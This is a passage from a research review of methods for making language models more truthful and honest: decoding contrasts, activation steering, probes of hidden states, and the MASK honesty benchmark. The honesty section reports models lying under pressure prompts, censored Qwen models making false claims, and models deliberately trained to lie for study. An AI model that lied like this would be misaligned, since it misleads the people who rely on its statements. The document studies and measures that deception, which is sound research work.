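Most people now use models that developers have trained to follow instructions, and these make fewer of the errors DoLa was meant to fix. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, examined 15 methods, five models and three benchmarks, though not every combination. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, 61.1% of Llama 3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA were already both true and informative under greedy decoding (temperature 0). For Qwen2.5 7B the figure was 76.1%. The most complete comparison is for Llama 3 8B:

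| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Inference-time intervention, which shifts activations | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| TRACE-LD, a learned correction to the logits | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% |
| Small set of trained added weights | 100 | 59.0% | 49.0% |
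| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Critique and revision of the first answer | 200 | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Neither DoLa nor contrastive decoding came near its earlier gains in this test. The results don't show that either method does harm, because a two-point difference on 100 questions is two answers. Sun reimplemented DoLa because the original code doesn't support Llama 3, and all seven settings scored below greedy decoding.

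Contrastive decoding again made the model more cautious. It raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93%, but lowered the share of informative ones from 69% to 61%. In a smaller test, with 50 questions for most settings, raising the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the share of informative answers from 76% to 42% and the share that were both true and informative from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness did not trend upward as the weight increased.

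Of these methods, TRACE-LD is the most similar to Chen and colleagues' retraining of the output matrix. It uses a small trained network to compute a correction for each token from the final hidden state and the highest logits. Sun trained it on 512 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. It changed 15% of the tokens. The changes were spread evenly over the response and almost evenly between function words and content words, which suggests that it hadn't learned to find the tokens that carry facts. It lowered the score on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, by 5.8 points. An earlier version, whose training data overlapped with 27% of the TruthfulQA test questions, had gained 7.5 points. The two versions also generated answers differently, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference in scores.

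The largest gains came from prompting. A chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason before it answers, also raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 75.6% to 81.2%. A version limited to 64 tokens did as well on TruthfulQA as the full one, and its answers were less than half as long as those from greedy decoding, so length alone can't explain the gain. Reasoning may not be the cause either, since asking for only a rewrite worked as well as asking for a critique and a rewrite. A prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker and weigh common beliefs reached 80.2% on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. That is close to telling the model what the benchmark is about, and Sun leaves it out of the main comparison.

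### How judges and token limits change the result

As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B passed 61.1% of the same greedy answers from Llama 3 8B, while two stricter judges, Qwen 235B and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 51% and 39.4%. TRACE-LD showed no clear gain or loss compared with greedy decoding under any of the three judges.

In self-critique, the model revises its own first answer. Whether the revisions scored higher depended on the judge. On the full set of 817 questions, with a different prompt from the one in the table, the revisions scored 3.1 points higher than the first answers with Llama as the judge and 2.7 higher with Qwen, but 3.9 lower with GPT-6 Astra.

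Part of the cause was an unequal token limit. The script allowed 128 tokens for a first answer and 256 for a revision, so 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. When the revision was shorter than the first answer, no judge's scores showed a clear difference. When it was longer, it scored 7.1 points higher with Llama as the judge and 7.4 points lower with GPT-6 Astra. Sun suggests that a longer answer contains more claims and so gives a strict judge more chances to find a false one. There were no human ratings to settle which judge was right. The chain-of-thought answers had been lost, so only the most lenient of the three judges scored them.

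### The cut-off without the contrast

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there, and they provide a more direct test of whether the contrast itself reduces errors. Several methods run the model a second time with worse input, such as an image with added noise, and subtract the second set of logits from the first. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these methods with the plausibility cut-off alone. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

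| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image, plus cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least informative parts of the image, plus cut-off | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off alone did better than both contrasts in two of the three models, and greedy decoding did best in all of them. The cut-off removes unlikely tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding and accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast in LLaVA with random noise of similar size, the captions were no worse. For the noisy-image method, the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.2 to 51.4.

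They also probed LLaVA's layers while it answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. From the eighth layer on, a probe could tell whether the object was present. But the run with worse input still contained most of this information, so the subtraction largely cancelled it out. The contrast methods mainly moved the threshold for answering "yes". Adding the same constant to the margin between "yes" and "no" for every question, which does nothing but move this threshold, gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than all three contrast methods tested and greedy decoding's 85.5%.

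This doesn't explain DoLa's original gains on TruthfulQA if the baseline there was greedy decoding, as it was in the examples Chuang and colleagues published. It does mean that a contrast method must be compared with both greedy decoding and noise before its gains count as evidence about truth.

### A more specific contrast

Contrasting two predictions might still work if the weaker one made the right kind of error. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) produces such a prediction by blocking the model's attention to punctuation and the marker that begins the text in early layers, and to the words that carry the question's meaning in middle layers. With both blocked, a model that had correctly named baseball as the most popular sport in Japan answered "Sumo". The method runs the two kinds of blocking separately, contrasts each with the normal prediction and averages the results. It is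 a borderline case of reweighting because it alters activations in the extra runs but changes only the logits in the run that writes the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, LayerCake raised MC1 from 34.7% to 40.1%, while DoLa lowered it to 34.2%. LayerCake also helped with more than misconceptions. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA from 41.1% to 51.1%. Unlike in the image tests, the kind of disturbance mattered. Blocking the meaningful words in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B raised MC1 from 34.2% to 37.7%, but blocking them in the last four layers lowered it to 29.2%. Wu and colleagues chose the layers by studying attention on TruthfulQA questions, so the gains on the other benchmarks are stronger evidence than the gains on TruthfulQA.

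### Adding truthful examples

All these contrasts rely on what the model has already learned. As Chuang and colleagues say of DoLa, they can't correct misinformation that the model picked up in training. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, bring in outside evidence in the form of questions with verified answers. The model reads these answers in advance, and the program stores its logits at each position together with a numerical summary of the preceding eight tokens. When the model later answers a new question, the program looks for stored passages similar to the last eight tokens and adds a weighted average of their logits to the model's own:

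$$l=l_{\text{model}}+\alpha\sum_i w_i\,l_i$$

Passages that are more similar get a larger weight *w*. If no passage is similar enough, the model's logits don't change. Ten example answers already give more than 300 stored positions.

The method raised the combined truth and informativeness score on TruthfulQA by 2.2 to 2.3 points in three instruction-tuned models and by 5.0 points in Gemma 2 9B. DoLa raised it by 0 to 1.0 points in the same tests. In Qwen2.5 7B, the method changed 37% of tokens in the quarter of positions where the model was least certain, and almost none where it was confident. It would therefore leave most of the model's confident misconceptions uncorrected.

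It is less clear that the stored examples supply facts. When Nguyen and colleagues took them from WikiQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, TruthfulQA scores still rose by 0.4 to 3.8 points. WikiQA examples would rarely answer TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, so part of the benefit probably comes from favouring the phrasing of accurate answers. Nguyen and colleagues did not test long responses such as biographies.

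### DoLa after factuality training

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) changed the model's weights instead and measured accuracy over whole paragraphs. They sampled several biographies or medical answers for each prompt, split them into claims and automatically checked each claim against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer responses with a larger share of supported claims. The table gives the percentage of correct claims about people and medical conditions not used in this training.

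| Method | Llama 1, biographies | Llama 1, medical | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 2, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | 63.0 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| With DoLa | 75.4 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| With factuality training | 81.2 | 70.7 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| With both | 86.4 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 79.4 |

Factuality training alone beat DoLa alone in all four comparisons. Adding DoLa to the training helped in three of them, which suggests that DoLa's contrast between layers sometimes uses information that training leaves unused. The gain on Llama 1 biographies came partly from making fewer claims. The average number of false claims fell from 3.75 to 2.00, but correct ones also fell, from 14.8 to 12.4. In the same model's medical answers, correct claims increased slightly and false ones decreased.

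Tian and colleagues also trained a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed. Training on these scores raised the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies from 56.8% to 78.3%, but barely helped with medical answers. So for the biographies, the model's output probabilities already contained a good deal of information about which claims were true. Extracting it required repeated answers to a separate question about each claim, which takes far more computation than comparing two predictions for the next token.

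## Truthfulness: what probes find and what editing activations changes

Tian and colleagues asked a model about each claim 20 times to estimate which claims were likely to be true, which is slow. If the model's hidden states already differ between true and false claims, a probe could detect the difference in a single pass. Changing the hidden states might then make the model's answers more truthful.

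### Training a probe

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe for correctness. Researchers pair each question with a correct answer and an incorrect one, preferably a mistake that the model itself generated. They run the model on the question followed by each answer and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each layer, they then fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h+b))}$$

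The vector *w* has one weight for each number in the hidden state *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training changes *w* and *b* but not the language model. The researchers choose the best layer on a second set of questions and test the probe on a third. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

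A high AUC on new questions shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but the later layers may not use that sum to pick a token. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model may also use information that a probe fails to find. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it in the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

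A probe may also pick up something other than truth. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to tell which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, so the classifier could spot them without the hidden states. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that probes with only two labels also have to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it.

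### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to change the signal that probes read. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers (5,918 pairs in all), and record the output of every head at the last token.
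2. Train a probe on each head with four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The best head reached 83.3%, while many did no better than guessing.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. The result gives a direction, θ. Measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along this direction.
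5. While the model writes, add a multiple of the direction to each chosen head's output *a* at every token:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Li and colleagues set the strength α to 15, so they moved each chosen head's activation by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range. For their main results, they found the directions using half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

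In the best-known result, the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The informative share in the table is this score divided by the share of true answers.

| Model, without and with the intervention | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
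| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Alpaca lost almost no informativeness, while Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA, lost about nine points. As the intervention on LLaMA 7B itself got stronger, the reply "I have no comment" became more common, and the combined score rose and then fell. The operator therefore has to choose how much informativeness to give up.

The intervention changed the models' generated answers much more than their ranking of multiple-choice answers. The share of questions where a true answer ranked first rose by only about four percentage points in Alpaca and six in Vicuna. Some of the improvement in generated answers may therefore come from a more careful way of answering.

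In LLaMA 7B, shifting activations along the difference between the averages raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it to only 31.2%. This is evidence that the model uses something along the chosen direction. The probe's weights, which separate true from false answers best, raised the score to only 34.8%, so the best direction for reading a property is evidently not always the best one for changing it.

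Prompting worked better than the intervention when each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. LLaMA 7B scored 49.5% with example answers in the prompt, 43.5% with the intervention and 51.4% with both. Li and colleagues also tested the TruthfulQA directions, without adjusting them, on ordinary factual questions. The model's accuracy at ranking the true answer above a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The directions therefore help somewhat on ordinary questions, but the model didn't have to write an answer in these tests.

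### Steering newer models

Results on newer models conflict. Sun found no gain from the intervention on Llama 3 8B, but reimplemented the method and tested only strengths from 0.5 to 5. If Sun used the same scale as the original, these strengths were all far below the 15 that Li and colleagues used.

*REAL* (2025) chose the attention heads differently and reports a large gain for Qwen2.5 7B. The share of true answers rose from 57.5% to 80.6%, and the share of informative ones from 25.8% to 39.8%. However, the product of the two was 14.8% before steering, whereas Sun found that 76.1% of the same model's answers were both true and informative. Even after steering, the model in *REAL* scored far below Sun's unsteered one. The studies used different judges and probably different prompts, so the steering in *REAL* may have done more to make up for a poor setup than to correct false beliefs.

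Adding the same vector to every answer can also spoil answers that were already right. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) gives this as a reason the original method performed worse than its own, which adjusts the strength to each response and leaves correct ones alone. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering directions into edits to the weights of individual components. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these edits achieved higher truthfulness than the other methods tested at a similar level of performance on mathematics, code and common-sense questions. The truthfulness score measured only whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one.

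Steering that raises accuracy on some prompts can badly lower it on others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering that makes models rely more on a supplied text than on what they learned in training. This raised accuracy when the text contained updated facts. But the steered models followed the text whether or not it was relevant, so every method significantly lowered accuracy when the text was a distractor. Performance on general benchmarks mostly held up.

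### When a probe picks a better answer

Li and colleagues motivated their method with a 40-point gap on TruthfulQA between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA 7B's own answers. But the tasks differ, since the probe only has to judge whether a given answer is true, which it would get right half the time by guessing, while the model has to produce a true answer itself. It would be fairer to have the probe choose among answers that the model wrote.

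Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this with 30 sampled answers to each question. They first looked for the best token to probe. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford". On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The best AUC based on output probabilities was 0.75.

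Using the probe to choose among the 30 answers improved accuracy most on questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of these questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but occasionally gave the right one. For these questions, the probe could use the hidden states to identify a correct answer that the model usually didn't give. Accuracy improved little where the model was already mostly right.

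Probes trained on one set of factual questions worked fairly well on others, but they rarely did better than the output probabilities on tasks that needed different skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals for truth and no universal one. A probe trained on trivia may therefore not catch errors in mathematics.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared a probe with several scores based on the model's output, including the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. The comparison used up to 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions, on facts such as who wrote a book or married a given person. For each question, the paper measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. On average across three models, the probe did 40% better, in relative terms, than the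 best output-based score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-*N* sampling can't use the probe's scores here because the correct answer isn't among the samples. Token-by-token reweighting could in principle produce such an answer, but it would have to favour the first token before the rest of the answer existed, and this probe scores complete answers.

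Reading a candidate answer can also help a model retrieve a fact, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. The probe's success therefore shows that the hidden states link the question to the right answer once both are in the text, but not that the model had retrieved the answer and then suppressed it.

### What the signal is made of

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where probes get their signal in 12 models. They blocked attention to the key words of a question and checked whether the probe's verdict on the model's answer changed. If a model had answered "Columbia" to a question about the capital of South Carolina, for example, the key words would be "capital" and "South Carolina". They called the signal *question-anchored* if the verdict changed and *answer-anchored* if it stayed the same.

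Two further tests by Luo and colleagues supported the division. In the first, they took correctly answered questions and replaced the key words with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction changed much more often where the signal was question-anchored. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, which greatly changed the probe's output in question-anchored cases and barely affected it in the others.

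Question-anchored signals were more common for well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions more accurately. In these cases, the probe seems to depend on how the answer fits what the model has stored about the subject. Answer-anchored signals were more common for obscure subjects. The text of an answer may reveal that the model is guessing, but a probe can't use it to tell whether Columbia is the right capital without information about the state in the question. Training a separate probe for each kind of signal and combining them raised the AUC on TriviaQA from 0.776 to 0.812 in Llama 3 8B.

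Even the signal from stored knowledge isn't specific to truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead a model to wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. To find such errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer came from an association with the subject. The change was usually small for little-known subjects because the model was guessing.

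In Llama 3 8B, detection methods separated the guesses from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on a strong association. The hidden states for these errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, which suggests that the methods mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to predict the type of error. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

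One of Li and colleagues' probes reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is surprising because popular misconceptions are probably often errors of association. The probe was tested on answers written for the benchmark rather than the model's own, and some of its accuracy may come from how the benchmark phrases true answers.

### Different routes to an answer

When a probe is right and a model's answer is wrong, the model is not necessarily withholding the truth. Liu and colleagues tested that explanation on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by comparing the probability that a model gave to each answer with the probability from a probe on its last layer. The table gives the results for GPT-J on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true-or-false statements (CREAK).

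| Percentage correct | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The model and the probe disagreed mostly where one of them was uncertain. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the model's did, so the probe often did well by being unsure where the model was confidently wrong. On some questions the model was right and the probe uncertain, which is why averaging the two helped. CREAK was the only dataset where Liu and colleagues found many cases of the probe being confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors there. They conclude that most disagreements come from different ways of reaching a prediction, not from an intent to give false answers.

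The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, the model's own answers beat the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still better by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

Villuri and colleagues found the cause of one such mismatch. They gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, with "yes" correct in exactly half of 1,200 cases. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, always answered "yes". The researchers then measured how well the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, and compared the result with a probe's.

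| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after one constant shift | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Most of the information the probe found in the smallest model was already in the logits, but the "yes" logit was too high in every case. Villuri and colleagues lowered it by a single constant, fitted on other arguments, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they moved the threshold. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its written replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

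A badly placed threshold might also explain GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK, since a model that gives nearly every true-or-false statement the same answer scores about 50%. Liu and colleagues suspect a better prompt would have changed this result.

A constant shift can't repair every mismatch. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's logits sometimes ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards, and moving the threshold didn't help. The choice of threshold also can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they compared the scores of different answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all those scores leaves the ranking unchanged. Their probe was trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned to use the information in the model's activations better than the model does. But it couldn't have learned who wrote a particular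 book from training questions about other books, so that information had to come from the model.

### Three kinds of factual error

A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital, it may never have learned that the capital is Canberra. It may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for this question. Or it may have retrieved Canberra and still given Sydney a higher logit.

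| What went wrong | How to recognise it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | The model can't supply it even in its original context | Outside evidence, more training data, or training to decline |
| It is stored but not retrieved | The model can supply it in context, but not in answer to a question | Reasoning before the answer, a better prompt, or suitable fine-tuning |
| It is retrieved but outweighed | The right answer appears in some samples, or close behind in the logits | Reweighting, steering, or a probe that chooses among samples |

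Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models lack a fact and how often they store it but have trouble retrieving it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text that precedes each one. They counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it more than half the time. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to retrieve it in response to four separate questions, two in each direction. For example, one question was where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question was which band played its first gig at that club.

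GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered directly. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but much harder to recall. Models were also worse at recalling the answers to reverse questions, although these were no harder when they were multiple choice. Strong models therefore get facts from Wikipedia wrong mostly because they fail to recall them.

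If a model lacks a fact, reweighting can supply it only from an outside source, such as the stored answers that Nguyen and colleagues used. Without such a source, the model can at most learn to decline. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions that had led to errors while still answering those they got right. The models then refused 82% of the questions where they had been guessing, but only 33% of those where a strong false association had misled them. This training therefore works best on errors whose hidden states differ most from those for correct answers.

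Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts that it has stored but can't retrieve directly. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but no more than 20% of facts that weren't stored. This may be why chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy even on simple trivia in Sun's tests. A change to decoding can make a model start to reason, but its layers still have to retrieve the fact.

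Fine-tuning can help or hinder retrieval, depending on the facts in the training set. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) trained models on questions about either well-known or obscure people, teams and places. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". The test questions had other answers, so the models couldn't succeed by repeating these three. Accuracy was 20.1% without fine-tuning, 37.4% after training on obscure subjects and 44.5% after training on well-known ones. The difference between the two training sets was largest on test questions about less popular subjects.

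Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a model that has one attention layer. Let *S* be the strength with which a subject's name alone points to the right answer. The model answers wrongly if its attention to the name falls too low:

$$\text{attention to the name}\ \le\ \frac{d}{S}$$

Here *d* is a constant, so a fact stored half as strongly needs twice as much attention. When a name is a weak clue to the answer, training rewards the model for attending to the type of question instead. For example, it learns to answer "actor" when asked for anyone's occupation. This habit carries over to other questions and keeps the model from using facts it still stores. In Llama 7B, training on obscure subjects did reduce attention to names. On a set of history questions, the model scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the examples, 58.8% after training on all of them and 55.6% after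 training on the lesser-known half.

Reweighting and steering are most promising when the model has retrieved the right answer but something else outweighs it. The large gains in Orgad and colleagues' test came partly from such questions, where the right answer appeared in a few of the 30 samples and a probe could pick it out. For Qwen3 0.6B, one constant shift was enough. For an error like Obama's birthplace, however, the hidden states may closely resemble those for a correct answer. A decoding rule or steering method that relies on them then has little information about which way to push, even if the model has stored the right answer.

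## Honesty: saying what the model believes

A model that can give the right answer may still give a false one because its instructions or training favour that answer. Better recall doesn't help in such cases. To measure honesty, researchers have to establish what the model believes and then check whether it says so when it has a reason not to.

### Separating belief from statement

Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They use a *pressure prompt* to give the model a reason to assert something false, such as a request for a press statement on behalf of someone the truth would embarrass. Separately, they ask the model about the same proposition three times with neutral prompts to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no propositions, they also check this belief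 indirectly with two further questions.

A judge model turns each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The tested model has lied if its neutral answers agree but its answer under pressure contradicts them. If the neutral answers conflict, MASK records that the model has no belief and doesn't count a lie. MASK scores accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

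In MASK, a belief is an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition doesn't directly describe hidden states, but a follow-up test suggests that the benchmark's honesty labels are meaningful. After each answer, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases MASK had marked as clearly honest or dishonest.

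The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Yet none of the main models openly stated its belief on more than 46% of the examples.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model counts as lying only if it has a consistent belief to contradict, and larger models more often gave consistent answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

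Developers have reported MASK scores for only a few of the latest frontier models, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post that previews a rerun. The closest substitute is *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which measured lying in 12 settings, some of them taken from MASK. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases and its 80-billion-parameter relative in 23.8%. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model lied more often than its 20-billion-parameter one, in 41.7% of cases compared with 25.6%. These rates aren't comparable with MASK scores, but they also show no steady improvement in honesty as models get larger.

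Ren and colleagues tried two ways to make Llama 2 more honest. The first added a sentence to the system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers. The second, LoRRA, measures how hidden states differ between instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest, then trains a small set of added weights so that the model's later layers produce states shifted in the honest direction. LoRRA is a weight-level change because it trains parameters, though people often describe it as an intervention on representations.

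| Gain in MASK honesty score, in percentage points | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the system prompt | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| LoRRA | 6.6 | 13.1 |

The models still lied a good deal with both methods. One sentence did about as well as training, which suggests that the models could already have answered honestly in many of the cases where they lied.

### Facts that training suppresses

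In MASK, the pressure to lie comes from a prompt, but it can also come from training. Several Chinese developers train their open models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to get two such models, both Qwen3, to reveal what they know. Both usually refused, deflected or made false claims, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge.

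The researchers took the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately from a pool of 960, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. For the remaining 90, they collected over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and checked them with a second model. They then sampled ten responses to each question, and a judge model marked every fact as stated, contradicted or absent.

| Technique | What it changes | Result |
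|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | Input | Not among the strongest |
| Earlier questions with correct answers, on other subjects | Input | Among the strongest |
| Plain text to continue, instead of a chat | Input | Among the strongest |
| Forced opening | Decoding | More true facts, but also more false claims in one model |
| Steering towards honesty | Hidden states | Not among the strongest |
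| Removing the direction linked to refusal | Weights | Not among the strongest |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | Weights | Among the strongest, and the best for the smaller model |

The largest gain came from fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller model. Across ten responses, it revealed 26% of the facts before training and 73% after. A fact counts as revealed if more responses state it than contradict it. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so these facts must already have been in the model. No technique removed all false answers.

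Much of the improvement may come from disrupting the suppression rather than encouraging honesty. When Casademunt and colleagues filled the context with ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness, honesty still rose markedly. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, also helped, though less than the honesty data. Perhaps the censorship training applied mostly to single questions in a chat, so a long context or a little further training weakens its effect. But training on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made the censored models less honest, so the answers also mattered.

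The two context changes also considerably raised the honesty scores of three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had each scored below 30 out of 100. Both changes reduced lies and refusals. Without the changes, these models already reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone had not made them candid.

Neither context change only reweights token probabilities, because the added text also changes the model's hidden states during the response. An operator could imitate the effect during decoding by running the model with and without the extra context and adding the difference between the logits. That difference would still depend on hidden states that the model computes only when it reads the extra context.

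The forced opening is the closest thing to a direct test of how decoding affects honesty. Casademunt and colleagues started the response with a rephrasing of the question and let the model continue. Refusals fell and both models stated more true facts, but false claims also became more common in the smaller model, which happened with no other technique. The opening got the model to talk about the subject, but what it then claimed depended on its unchanged layers.

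No published study appears to have tested contrastive decoding, value-guided decoding or a retrained output matrix on a benchmark that separates belief from accuracy. In the smaller censored model, best-of-ten sampling would have had little to choose from, because the ten responses revealed only about a quarter of the facts. A method that works token by token could do more, but it would need a signal for when the model is about to say something it doesn't believe.

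### The dispute over steering

Steering was not among the best techniques for the censored models, and it had only a weak effect in an earlier comparison of honesty techniques, which Anthropic published in November 2025. That study tested a varied set of dishonest models, including some that researchers had trained to lie. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, an online summary of the study, reports that simple approaches worked best. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, and prompting also did well.

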